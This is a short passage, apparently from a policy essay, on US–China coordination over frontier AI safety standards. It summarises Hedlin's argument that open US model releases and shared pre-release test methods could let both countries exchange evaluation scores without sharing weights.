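The developers hardest to reach also have the strongest models, so governments have to do some of the work. Hedlin argues that China would be more likely to accept common safety standards if the United States also published frontier open models, because both sides would then be limiting something of their own. Otherwise an American proposal could look like an excuse to hold back China's industry. A release panel could help by publishing test methods that a Chinese institute could use on a Chinese model before release.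 The two bodies could then exchange scores without sharing weights.
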